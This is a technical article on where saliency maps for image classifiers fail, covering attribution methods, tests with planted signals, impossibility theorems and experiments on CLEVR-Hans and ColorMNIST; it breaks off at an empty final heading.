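# When saliency maps fail: models that rely on global properties, feature combinations or missing features

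## Saliency maps and how planted signals test them

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed set of classes, such as two species of tern, or X-rays with and without a tumour. It computes a number for each class, called the class score, and predicts the class with the highest score. A saliency map attempts to explain one such prediction by giving each pixel a number for its importance to the class score. The map has the same height and width as the image, and people usually view it as a heatmap. Researchers also call it an attribution map and call the procedures that compute it attribution methods.

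The main practical use of these maps is to catch classifiers that get the right answer for the wrong reason. A network will learn almost any pattern in its training data that predicts the label, including accidents of data collection. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network trained to detect hip fractures that based its decisions on the type of scanner. An engineer who sees a heatmap highlight a printed tag in the corner of an X-ray has good reason to distrust the classifier, but only if the classifier relies on the highlighted pixels. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes the model's output.

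### The attribution methods

The image x is a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, and S(x) is the score of the class in question.

The simplest map is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear score, S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where the size of the weight wᵢ shows how much pixel i counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ. The gradient map measures how much the score would change if pixel i changed by a tiny amount. A colour pixel has red, green and blue values, so it has three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value, which leaves one number per pixel.

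Gradient maps tend to look speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) conjecture that the speckle comes from derivatives that fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to people. Their method makes n copies of the image, adds random noise to each and averages their gradient maps. They saw little change in the averaged map beyond 50 copies.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. According to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), this is a first-order estimate of how the score would change if the input went to zero. Because of the multiplication, any pixel with a value of 0 gets an attribution of zero. In Smilkov and colleagues' example of a black ball on a white background, if 0 encodes black, this includes every pixel of the ball, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

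Setting a pixel to zero is one way to remove it from an image. An attribution method measures each feature's contribution against a baseline, a reference input that stands for "nothing there". For image networks, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, recommend a black image, on which the class score is close to zero. Other researchers use a blurred copy of the image, the average of the data or a sample of training images. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method in this family has a reference point, whether or not its users state one.

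*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a linear example to show what the baseline does. Two investments x₁ and x₂ grow into a final capital C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, and the investor puts in x₁ = 100,000 and x₂ = 1,000 dollars, so C = 115,000. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so the next dollar should go into the second. Gradient times input, with zero as the baseline, shows how much of the final capital came from each investment: 1.05 × 100,000 = 105,000 from the first and 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 from the second. The two methods rank the investments in opposite order, and each ranking is correct for what it measures.

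The two contributions add up to 115,000, which is the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness. With a different baseline, x₁ = 100,000 and x₂ = 0, which takes the first investment as given, the first contribution drops to 0 and the second stays at 10,000. Completeness still holds, since 115,000 − 105,000 = 10,000. The second investment now receives the entire attribution, although the model and the input have not changed.

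In a linear model, gradient times input is complete with a zero baseline. In a network it generally is not, because the slope at the input can differ from the slope on the way there. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there on. With baseline 0 and input 2 the output has risen by 1, yet the slope at 2 is zero, so both the gradient and gradient times input report that x had no importance. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

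IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives the correct attribution of 1. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness for almost any network.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For a model, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature switches from its baseline value to its actual value, taken over all possible orders of switching the features one at a time. The changes within any one order add up to the whole difference in score between input and baseline, so the Shapley values do too, which satisfies completeness. Exact calculation is infeasible for images, because a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be switched in 10,000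 factorial orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, a framework that gives each feature an importance value of this kind. Its implementations for images approximate these values.

LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), works with any classifier and needs no access to its internals. It samples inputs near the one being explained, runs the classifier on them and fits a sparse linear model to the results. According to *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), features with large coefficients are considered important. For images, the features are usually superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels, and every pixel in a patch gets the same score.

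*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method of the same name that maps the image regions that matter for a class. It uses the gradients of the class score at the network's last convolutional layer to weight that layer's filter responses. A convolutional layer applies the same set of small filters at every position of its input. The map is coarse because, by the last such layer, the grid of positions is much coarser than the image.

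### Why natural images give no ground truth

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input give identical answers on a linear model if both use the zero baseline, but on real networks the methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that when Krishna and others compared six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. When two maps conflict, at most one can fully describe what the classifier relied on, and possibly neither does. Finding out which would require a ground truth, an independent record of the correct answer.

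*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) uses an X-ray example to show why saliency maps are hard to check. A cancer classifier is trained on images from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The centre has many more patients with cancer, and it prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner of its images. The classifier could learn to recognise tumours, detect the timestamp, or do some of both. If a saliency map highlights lung tissue and leaves the corner dark, the classifier may be sound, but it is equally possible that the classifier relies on the timestamp and the map has missed it. High accuracy does not show which is true, because both strategies produce it.

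Sundararajan and colleagues faced the same problem, because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate a misbehaving attribution method from a misbehaving model or from side effects of the test itself. One such test deletes the pixels a map ranks highest and measures how far the score drops, but the score may drop only because an image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged maps by eye and asked, among other things, whether the highlights fall on the object. A map can meet that criterion by highlighting what a person would look at, even if the network uses something else. Ancona and colleagues warn of this bias, and Zhou and colleagues doubt that smoother maps are more correct.

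Someone who already suspects that a model relies on the timestamp doesn't need a saliency map. They can add the timestamp to an image, or paint it out, and compare the two predictions. Saliency maps are for finding artefacts nobody has thought of, and these may be hard to imagine. For example, in MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, Serena Booth named image resolution as a cue that a network could use without anyone seeing it.

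### Planting a signal

A planted signal is a feature that the experimenter adds to the training data and ties to the label, so that the trained model's reliance on it is known. Applied to X-rays, the procedure of Zhou and colleagues starts with images that carry no marks. The experimenter replaces each true diagnosis with the result of a coin toss, so that about half of the images are labeled "cancer" regardless of what they show. The experimenter then prints a timestamp on every image whose new label is "cancer", leaves the other images unchanged, trains a classifier on these data, and tests it on further images prepared in the same way.

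After the coin toss, nothing in the original picture, including tumours, predicts the label, so a classifier that ignores the timestamp will get 50% right on average. If the trained classifier gets 95% right, then, barring luck, it must be using the timestamp. On a test set of 200 images, the probability of guessing 190 or more correctly is less than one in 10⁴³.

The experimenter can also use a biased coin, keeping each label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. The best expected accuracy without the timestamp is then the larger of r and 1 − r. If r = 0.8, a classifier that is right 90% of the time must use the timestamp, but it may also use the tumours, and then no single division of importance between them is correct. The timestamp is the sole source of information about the label only when r = 0.5.

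Tests with planted signals can go wrong if they don't check which features the model uses. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and others planted a background that perfectly predicted whether a picture showed a dog or a bird, and treated the background as the region a correct map should highlight. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on that dataset and found that it could classify accurately from either the background or the animal alone. A map that highlighted the dog would therefore have failed the test even though it might have been right.

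Adebayo and colleagues (2022) also establish reliance a second way, by testing the trained model directly. They take images that lack the planted signal and that the model does not assign to the class tied to it, then add the signal. The fraction of predictions that switch to that class is the spurious score. Models that score above 0.85 count as relying on the signal, and models that score below 0.1 for every signal and class serve as a comparison group. This test is close to the definition of reliance because it changes only the feature and measures the effect on the output.

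With reliance established, the experimenter needs a way to mark the map. The effective region of a planted signal is the set of pixels that the manipulation alters; for the timestamp it is a small rectangle in the corner. (If different classes get different signals, the union of all their regions counts, the joint effective region.) The score is the attribution percentage, Attr%, the share of the map's total absolute attribution that falls inside the region F:

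Attr%(F) = Σ |sᵢ| over the pixels in F ÷ Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

Here sᵢ is the number that the map gives to pixel i. When the classifier is nearly perfect and the labels were random, Attr% should be close to 100%. A lower value has to be judged against the size of the region, because a map that spreads its attribution evenly scores the percentage of the image that the region covers. A timestamp of 50 by 10 pixels covers about 1% of a 224 by 224 image, so a score of 40% means that the method has found something. If the planted signal covered 40% of the image, the same score would be no better than the even map's.

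The test examines attribution methods, and the classifier it produces has learned to read timestamps and is useless for anything else. Zhou and colleagues recommend first training a model that is certain to use a known feature and checking whether the planned method finds that feature, before applying the method to the model of interest.

### The favourable case and three harder ones

A small visible mark such as the timestamp is the easiest test for a saliency method. All the information sits in a few neighbouring pixels, erasing them changes the prediction, and anyone who sees that corner highlighted can tell at once what the classifier was using. Experiments support this. Zhou and colleagues found that SHAP tracked the network's growing reliance on a signal most consistently when the signal was a watermark, and Adebayo and colleagues found that methods which picked out a known hospital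 tag struggled with a blurred background. A method that passes with a watermark may therefore still fail on other signals, and this is a serious concern when a model relies on global properties, feature combinations or missing features.

One is non-localized reliance, where the model relies on a property that no small set of pixels carries by itself. Suppose the cancer centre prints no timestamp, but its scanner produces slightly softer images. A classifier can learn to use this softness, which isn't confined to any one part of the image.

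Another is interaction, where the effect of one feature on the output depends on the value of another. Suppose that images from the centre carry a timestamp and a logo, and that either is enough for the classifier to predict "cancer". Erasing only one of them doesn't change the prediction, because the other is still there.

In the last case, the model relies on a missing feature. A classifier trained on the planted timestamps can label a clean image "no cancer" because its corner has no timestamp.

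A map can do badly on such a case for two reasons. One is a method error, where a correct pixel map exists but the attribution method does not produce it. In the flat function above, for example, the correct attribution for x is 1, which a map can express as a single number, but the gradient gives 0. Integrated Gradients fixes this error without changing the form of the map.

A format limit is a failure that no map of one number per pixel could avoid. Suppose the timestamp and the logo are each a single feature, and the score is 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the map's numbers for any set of marks must add up to the drop in score when those marks are erased. When both marks are present, erasing either one alone leaves the score at 1, so each mark's number must be 0. But erasing both lowers the score by 1, so the two numbers must also add up to 1, which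 is impossible. Ancona and colleagues prove that attributions from Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and several related methods match the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly. A better attribution method does not help here, because conveying the missing information requires a different form of explanation.

Attr% detects only part of this. If the value is low for a planted timestamp, the saliency method has made an error, because a map could have put all its weight on the timestamp. But if the planted signal is a blurred background, a map can score 100% by putting all its weight on the background, and a reader who does not already know about the blur cannot tell from the map whether the classifier used the blur, the background's colour or some object in it.

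## What one number per pixel can and cannot express

A saliency map gives one number per position in the image, so models that rely on different things can have the same map for the same image. An explanation of a prediction should let a reader tell such models apart, which the map alone cannot do. For example, a map can mark every pixel of a blurred background without showing whether the prediction depended on the blur.

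No heatmap can fully meet the requirement that an explanation should separate models. A map of a 224 by 224 image holds 50,176 numbers, while a large network has millions of weights, so a great many networks must produce the same map. This matters only when the difference between the networks would change what the reader does next, as it would between a cancer classifier that relies on the colour cast of one hospital's scanner and one that relies on how dense the tissue looks.

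Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, make the requirement precise. They start with a set of functions that the model might be, such as all those a certain learning algorithm could produce. Knowing the prediction for an image x₀ leaves only the functions with that output at x₀. The explanation then rules out every function that would have had a different explanation at x₀. If the remaining functions are as varied as before, the reader has learned nothing of substance about the model. They measure variety by Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random labels, and call an explanation informative if it lowers this number.

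### Redness and brightness

Models that rely on different properties of an image can share a saliency map. For example, suppose a uniform white patch has red, green and blue values R = G = B = 1, and a black baseline has R = G = B = 0. One model scores the patch by its redness, f = R, and another by its brightness, f = (R + G + B)/3. Both models give 1 for the white patch and 0 for the black baseline.

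Both functions are linear, so gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all agree on the contributions:

| Model | Red | Green | Blue | Sum over channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redness, f = R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Brightness, f = (R + G + B)/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Summing over the channels leaves one number per position and makes the two maps identical, although the models differ. Setting R to 0, which turns the patch cyan, lowers the redness score from 1 to 0 but the brightness score only to 2/3.

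This limit comes from the format of one number per pixel, so a better attribution method would not remove it. Suppose the patch has n identical pixels and each model averages over them. Because both models treat the pixels alike, any method that satisfies completeness and gives equal pixels equal credit must assign 1/n to every pixel for both models.

A method without completeness can produce different numbers for the two models. The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, which keeps the largest absolute derivative across the three channels, assigns 1/n to each pixel for the redness model and 1/(3n) for the brightness model. But the maps differ only in scale, and a brightness model with the score R + G + B would also get 1/n. Heatmap software usually removes this difference by rescaling each map so that the strongest pixel always has the same colour.

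Maps of trained networks also look alike even when correct maps could differ. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021), the gradient, Integrated Gradients and two other methods highlighted all the objects in an image to some degree, whichever kind of reasoning the model used. The objects occupied different pixels, so a correct map could have distinguished the models, and the failure counts as a method error. *Feature salience* (2026) also reports similar maps for models trained with and without a link between lightness and class.

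### Keeping the colour channels separate

Showing the channels as three separate heatmaps, instead of adding them up, lets a reader tell the redness model from the brightness model. In the table, their values are (1, 0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This is an easy and sensible precaution when a colour cue is suspected. It does not refute the argument, which assumes one number per position, but it does show that part of the loss comes from a display step that people could skip.

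Separate maps for red, green and blue help only with properties that differ between channels. In a grey image the three channels are equal, but models may still rely on different properties. Suppose two neighbouring grey pixels have values a = 1 and b = 0. One model's score is their contrast, |a − b|, which is a very small piece of texture. Another's is their total light, a + b. Both scores are 1. With a black baseline, pixel b already has its baseline value, so Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give it 0 and give pixel a 1 under both models. Yet if b rises to 1, the contrast score falls to 0 and the total rises to 2. Splitting each grey value into red, green and blue gives three maps, each of which is the same for both models.

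### Comparing maps over many images

A second image separates these two models. With a = 1 and b = ½, Integrated Gradients yields (1, −½) for the contrast model and (1, ½) for the total. (A heatmap of absolute values would still look the same for both.) In general, completeness puts a limit on how much two models can differ if their maps always agree. Write Aᵢ(f, x) for the attribution of pixel i, and x′ for the baseline. Completeness requires

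Σ Aᵢ(f, x) = f(x) − f(x′)

for every input x. Suppose that models f and g have equal maps on every input, with the same fixed baseline. Their totals are then equal too, so f(x) − f(x′) = g(x) − g(x′), and rearranging gives

f(x) − g(x) = f(x′) − g(x′)

The right-hand side does not depend on x, so f and g differ only by a constant. A constant can change the predicted class but not how the score responds to a change in the image, so the two models rely on the same things. This holds even for maps that add up the colour channels. The complete collection of maps therefore contains the information that any single map or small set of maps lacks.

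This result counts in favour of saliency maps, but less than it seems to. The proof uses only the total of each map, which anyone can obtain by running the model on the image and on the baseline. It doesn't depend on how the method divides that total among the pixels. Rescaling a heatmap discards the total, so the guarantee no longer holds. For example, the rescaled maps of the redness and brightness models are identical on uniform patches of any colour that contains some red. The proof also requires the same baseline for every image. If each image has its own baseline, such as a blurred copy of itself, the last equation only links each image to its copy, and the models may differ by more than a constant.

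The number of possible inputs is also very large. A single pixel with 256 levels per channel can take about 16.8 million colours. A reader who already suspects colour needs only a well-chosen pair of images, since a pure red patch scores 1 for redness and 1/3 for brightness. But that reader could compare the two scores without using the maps.

Theoretical work on auditing is divided about how much pooled explanations help a reader who has no such suspicion. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers auditors who check a collection of predictions and explanations for consistency, and proves that the number of queries they need can become impractically large when inputs have many dimensions. These auditors want to know whether a provider has made the explanations up, which is a different question from what an honest set of maps reveals. *XAudit* (2022)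 is closer to the second question, and its results are more encouraging overall. Its worst-case results are pessimistic and vary widely between explanation methods, but in its experiments every type of explanation tested significantly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed.

### Looking at the image

A heatmap highlights regions of a picture without showing which of their properties the network used. Viewers may overlook this because they can see what the highlighted regions contain. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) discusses a picture that a network classified as a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker. The map highlighted the black eye and the red stripe on the bird's head, but left open whether the network had used their colour, their shape or both. Medical signals have the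 same problem. According to *Signal or noise?*, an evaluation of attribution methods on electrocardiograms, a highlighted T-wave could point to the wave's height, its shape, or the QT interval, which ends with the T-wave.

The heatmap narrows the possibilities to properties of the highlighted region. Whether this is enough depends on how many of those properties could plausibly separate the classes. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* with 1,150 participants recruited online. Each participant studied five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps from one method, then predicted the classifier's output on seven new images without heatmaps. Each participant completed three such rounds. The study used three classifiers, each with different groups of people. A control group received heatmaps that did not depend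 on the classifier, in case any heatmap at all makes people pay more attention.

The maps helped most with a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. In the last round, people who had seen no maps predicted its output correctly 62.9% of the time, and people who had seen Grad-CAM maps 84.1%. The gains were smaller for a classifier of two plant families whose leaves look alike in outline. Gradient maps raised people's accuracy from 76.8% to 88.7% in the second round, but only from 78.6% to 82.4% in the third. The last classifier had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, and Colin and colleagues chose its images so that half of its predictions were wrong. None of the six methods they tried significantly improved people's predictions for this classifier.

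Colin and colleagues suggest that attribution methods show where to look but not what to look at. A husky and the snow behind it occupy different pixels, so the highlighted location is enough to tell which one the classifier used. Two kinds of fox have ears in the same place, and a highlighted ear does not show whether the classifier used its width, tip or colour. Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look, and found that the maps helped less when the regions were more similar. Neither the usual scores for how faithful a map is to the model nor the visual complexity of the maps accounted for the failure on foxes. The evidence is only a correlation over three tasks, and the fox task may have been harder for other reasons.

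### Features other than pixels

If pixels are the wrong units, an explanation can use other features. For the white patch, a list of three features, "average red", "average green" and "average blue", gives the right answer for both models. This again abandons the one number per pixel, and it works only if the list contains the right features. A list with the single feature "patch present" assigns 1 to the patch under both models, as the heatmap did.

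Achtibat and colleagues take their features from inside the network. They build on layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the neurons of the last layer and passes each share back, layer by layer, to the pixels. Their version, Concept Relevance Propagation, passes the score back through only one chosen channel, which is the set of one filter's responses. It produces a heatmap and a total for each channel, along with example images in which that channel mattered most. For the woodpecker, the analysis ranked channels for a dotted texture highest, although the ordinary map had highlighted the head. People still have to name the channels, and Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that labels such as "dots" and "red spot" are based on their own interpretation of the example images.

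*Explaining in Style* (2021) abandons heatmaps on the grounds that they are poor at showing attributes without a location, such as size or colour, and cannot show how a highlighted area would have to change. Its system, StylEx, uses a trained classifier's outputs to help train an image generator, then searches the generator's internal controls for those that alter the classifier's output. The user sees the original image next to versions with one attribute changed, each with its new class probability. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the attributes included eye shape and whether the mouth was open. Changing only an image's colour would distinguish the redness model from the brightness model. But this works only if the generator has learned a control for the relevant property. StylEx uses the classifier in training because a generator trained without it may not learn that control and can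 leave out fine details, such as signs of disease in a retinal scan.

### Two impossibility theorems

Two papers prove general limits on attribution. The losses they describe would remain even if a saliency map kept the colour channels separate, though neither paper proves anything about redness and brightness specifically.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, consider networks that are piecewise linear, as many common image networks are. The space of inputs divides into regions, and within each region the score has the form f(x) = w·x + b, with D weights for D input values and one bias b. They ask for two properties:

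- Weak dependence: within a region, the map stays the same for all inputs and depends only on that region's w and b. The gradient map satisfies this, since it is simply w.
- Completeness, in a looser sense than before: some fixed rule can recover the score from the map and the input. The numbers need not add up to it.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, in general, no saliency map has both. The proof counts numbers. Within a region, weak dependence makes the map a function of w and b, which are D + 1 numbers, but the map has only D. So there are two different pairs, (w, b) and (w′, b′), with the same map. A rule that recovers the score from the map and the input would have to return w·x + b for one model and w′·x + b′ for the other. It sees the same map and the same input in both cases, so the two expressions must be equal at every x in the region, and that is only possible if the pairs were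 equal after all. (The counting step assumes that the map varies continuously with w and b. Without this, one could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, though nobody could read such a map.)

Using a baseline does not remove the conflict, because the rule must then recover the difference between two scores, and the biases in the region containing the image generally do not cancel those in the region containing the baseline. They cancel if the network has no biases, or if the image and the baseline lie in the same region.

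Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, so it cannot satisfy weak dependence. In an example from the paper, the score is x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). All three points lie in the region where x₁ has three times the weight of x₂, yet the ranking of the two inputs reverses because the share of the path from the baseline that lies in each region differs from point to point.

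The theorem rules out a single map that shows both how the score responds to small changes and how the whole score came about. It does not show that a map must confuse models that rely on different things. The gradient of a linear model leaves out the bias, but two linear models that differ only in their bias respond identically to every change of input. Srinivas and Fleuret use more numbers to explain the whole score. Their full-gradients assign importance to the network's biases as well as to the inputs, and these contributions add up exactly to the score. For the flat function from the previous section, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, the input contributes 0 and the constant 1 at the front contributes the whole score. To display the result, they merge it into one heatmap, using absolute values and rescaling, and they point out that this heatmap is subject to the theorem like any other.

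*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) shows that complete and linear attribution methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, may be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves, for instance whether the score would rise or fall if a feature increased slightly. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. The theorem assumes that the class of models is moderately rich, so that a model can have one shape near the image and another further away, and that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the inference is about.

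An example with one feature shows why. Let x be the brightness of a patch, with a black baseline of 0 and an actual value of 0.5. Model A's score is x. Model B's score is 3x up to x = 0.25 and 1 − x above that. Both models score 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the actual value. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to this change in score, so the single feature gets an attribution of 0.5 in both models. But making the patch slightly brighter raises A's score and lowers B's.

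If we add the same function of the other features to both models, their full maps are still identical. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values credit A and B entirely to x, and by linearity the added function contributes the same attributions to both maps. Whatever rule a reader applies, they will therefore answer "rises" with the same probability p for both models. They will be right with probability p for model A and 1 − p for model B, the same as if they ignored the map and guessed "rises" with probability p.

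The result of Bilodeau and colleagues does not depend on having one number per pixel, since x in the example has its own number. They prove that such pairs exist in a rich class of models, but not that trained networks often behave like model B, so the result is compatible with SHAP finding a planted watermark in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues. The result also concerns only one kind of question, how small changes affect the score. An attribution of 0.5 correctly measures how far brightness raised the score above the baseline in both models, and is misleading only if read as a slope. The gradient, which is 1 for A and −1 for B, measures the effect of small changes directly, as does brightening the patch and running the model again.

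The gradient does not solve the problem in general either. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient explanation is not informative, in their sense, on the set of all differentiable functions, because fixing the slope at one point hardly restricts what the function does elsewhere. SHAP is likewise uninformative on the set of all decision trees. The gradient becomes informative if the function's slopes and curvature are known to be small, and SHAP becomes informative if the trees are shallow. Another remedy is an explanation guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the input. These proofs are for tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave the consequences for image classifiers to later work.

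## Colour, texture and shape in the same pixels

Suppose a classifier of computer-generated scenes assigns a picture to class A, and its heatmap highlights a red metal cube. Suppose also that the heatmap highlights the right object, in that removing the cube lowers the class score and removing any other object does not. The classifier may have recognised the cube by its hue, its material, its size or its square outline. The heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not which of these properties the classifier used.

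Editing the picture can show which property the classifier uses. If repainting the cube blue changes the score, the classifier relies on hue. Replacing the shiny metal with matt rubber tests for material, shrinking the cube tests for size, and swapping it for a red metal sphere tests for outline. A very sharp saliency map could help a little, because an outline cue lies along the edges while a colour cue fills the faces. But it couldn't distinguish size from outline, which both show at the edges, or hue from material, which both show on the faces. On a small object, Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse even to separate the edges from the faces.

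This matters most when someone wants to repair the classifier. If the classifier relies on the redness of a cube that defines the class, an engineer can't crop out the colour, as they could a printed tag, without also removing the cube.

### Grey cubes and metal spheres

In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) deliberately planted properties of this kind in CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it. In most of the earlier datasets they list, the misleading feature had its own pixels, such as a coloured spot in the corner, and a user could correct the model by directing it to other pixels. In CLEVR-Hans, the misleading feature is on the objects that define the class. Stammer and colleagues compare heatmaps to a child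 who points at something but cannot explain why it matters. Zhou and colleagues later planted shifts of hue and brightness, but over large parts of the image.

The smaller version of the dataset has three classes:

| Class | Rule | Planted regularity in training and validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is grey | The large cube has a random colour |
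| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is metal | The small sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None | No change |

Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images and 750 test images. A network that relies on the grey of the cube will do well on the validation images and badly on the test images. Over five training runs, a convolutional network averaged 99.6% on the validation images and 70.3% on the test images.

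The grey cubes caused most of the trouble, and the metal spheres caused little. The size of the drop in accuracy fits this. CLEVR objects come in eight colours. If the test set uses them equally often, a network that recognises class 1 only when the cube is grey, and makes no other mistakes, gets one in eight of the class 1 images right. Its average over the three classes is (12.5 + 100 + 100)/3 = 70.8%. Other mixtures of errors could produce the same average, so the match is only suggestive. The small effect of the metal spheres shows that a network does not always rely on a planted signal.

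Stammer and colleagues then tried to correct the network through its Grad-CAM maps, which were vague at first. During training they penalised any difference between the map and a mask of the objects in the class rule. The new maps clearly highlighted the relevant objects, but the network failed on almost as many test images as before, with an accuracy of 70.8%. An engineer who judged the network by its maps would have approved of the second version.

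Their explanation is that a mask can only divide pixels into relevant and irrelevant ones. The large cube is part of the rule, so the mask has to include its pixels, which also contain its grey colour. The mask has no way to show that the cube matters but its colour doesn't.

Masks did raise test accuracy on the larger version of the dataset, from 84.5% to 89.3%. This version has seven classes, four with a planted regularity. Some of the errors may have come from reliance on the wrong objects, which a mask can correct. According to Stammer and colleagues, grey is also a weaker clue in this version, because more images of other classes contain a large grey cube on its own.

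Their remedy is a different classifier with two modules. The first turns the image into a table of each object's shape, size, colour, material and position, and the second predicts the class from that table. Integrated Gradients then assigns importance to the table's entries, so "grey" and "cube" get separate scores. A standard attribution method can therefore show reliance on colour once colour is an input feature, which indicates that the earlier explanations failed because they scored pixels.

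Without correction, this model scored 81.7% on the test images of the smaller dataset. With feedback on the table entries that matched the true class rules, it scored 91.3%. Stammer and colleagues also tried a single rule for all classes, that grey should never count. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. If the overall figure is the average of the three classes, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%.

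The table exists only because the first module was trained on scenes with labels for every object's colour, material and other properties. The feedback was also simulated, using perfect knowledge of the class rules. A hospital has no such complete list of properties for its X-rays, and if nobody thought to list a scanner's colour cast, the table would have no entry for it.

### Digits whose colour gives away the answer

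MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. In ColorMNIST, each digit class has its own colour in the training images, so a network can learn to classify digits by either colour or shape. Stammer and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a network that classified a zero as a nine because the zero had the colour of the training nines. The map correctly highlighted the digit but did not show why the prediction was wrong.

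Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, inverted the colours at test time, so that each digit appeared in a colour associated with another class. A network with ordinary training got 0.2% of these images right. Random guessing gets 10%, so a score close to zero is strong evidence that the network was relying on colour.

Rieger and colleagues then tested whether any of three penalties on the network's explanations could shift the network from colour to shape. The first penalty acts on the squared gradient at the pixels. The second uses Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. The third, their own, uses contextual decomposition, which takes a group of pixels and splits the output of every layer into two parts, β for the group's contribution and γ for everything else. At the last layer, the class score is β + γ, and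 β is the group's importance.

The idea is to apply this to one pixel at a time. A single pixel has a colour but no shape, so its β can reflect only colour. Shape depends on many pixels together and ends up in γ. Penalising β for single pixels should discourage reliance on colour without discouraging reliance on shape. A gradient doesn't separate the two. It can be large at a pixel on a digit's stroke because the network uses the pixel's colour or because it uses the pixel as part of a curve, so penalising the gradient discourages both uses.

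For comparison, Rieger and colleagues ran the same penalties on DecoyMNIST, where the misleading feature is a grey patch in a corner of the image:

| Training | ColorMNIST, test accuracy | DecoyMNIST, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| Squared gradients | 0.2% | 99.0% |
| Expected Gradients | 10.0% | 97.8% |
| Contextual decomposition | 31.0% | 97.2% |

All three penalties work when the misleading feature occupies separate pixels. When it shares pixels with the digit, the squared-gradient penalty does not help, and Expected Gradients reaches 10% accuracy only by making the network give the same answer for every image. With contextual decomposition, accuracy is well above chance, but the network still misreads more than two thirds of the digits. Rieger and colleagues point out that converting the images to grey would have solved the problem, but they used colour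 because it is easy to add and measure.

They also tried penalising differences between the attributions for the red, green and blue channels, and accuracy stayed at chance. This weakens the case for using separate channel maps to correct a model. It is weaker evidence against showing the maps to a reader, because a penalty can fail due to optimisation problems even if the maps contain the right information. Someone comparing the three channel maps of a misread zero might still have suspected that the model was relying on colour.

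### What people learned from the maps

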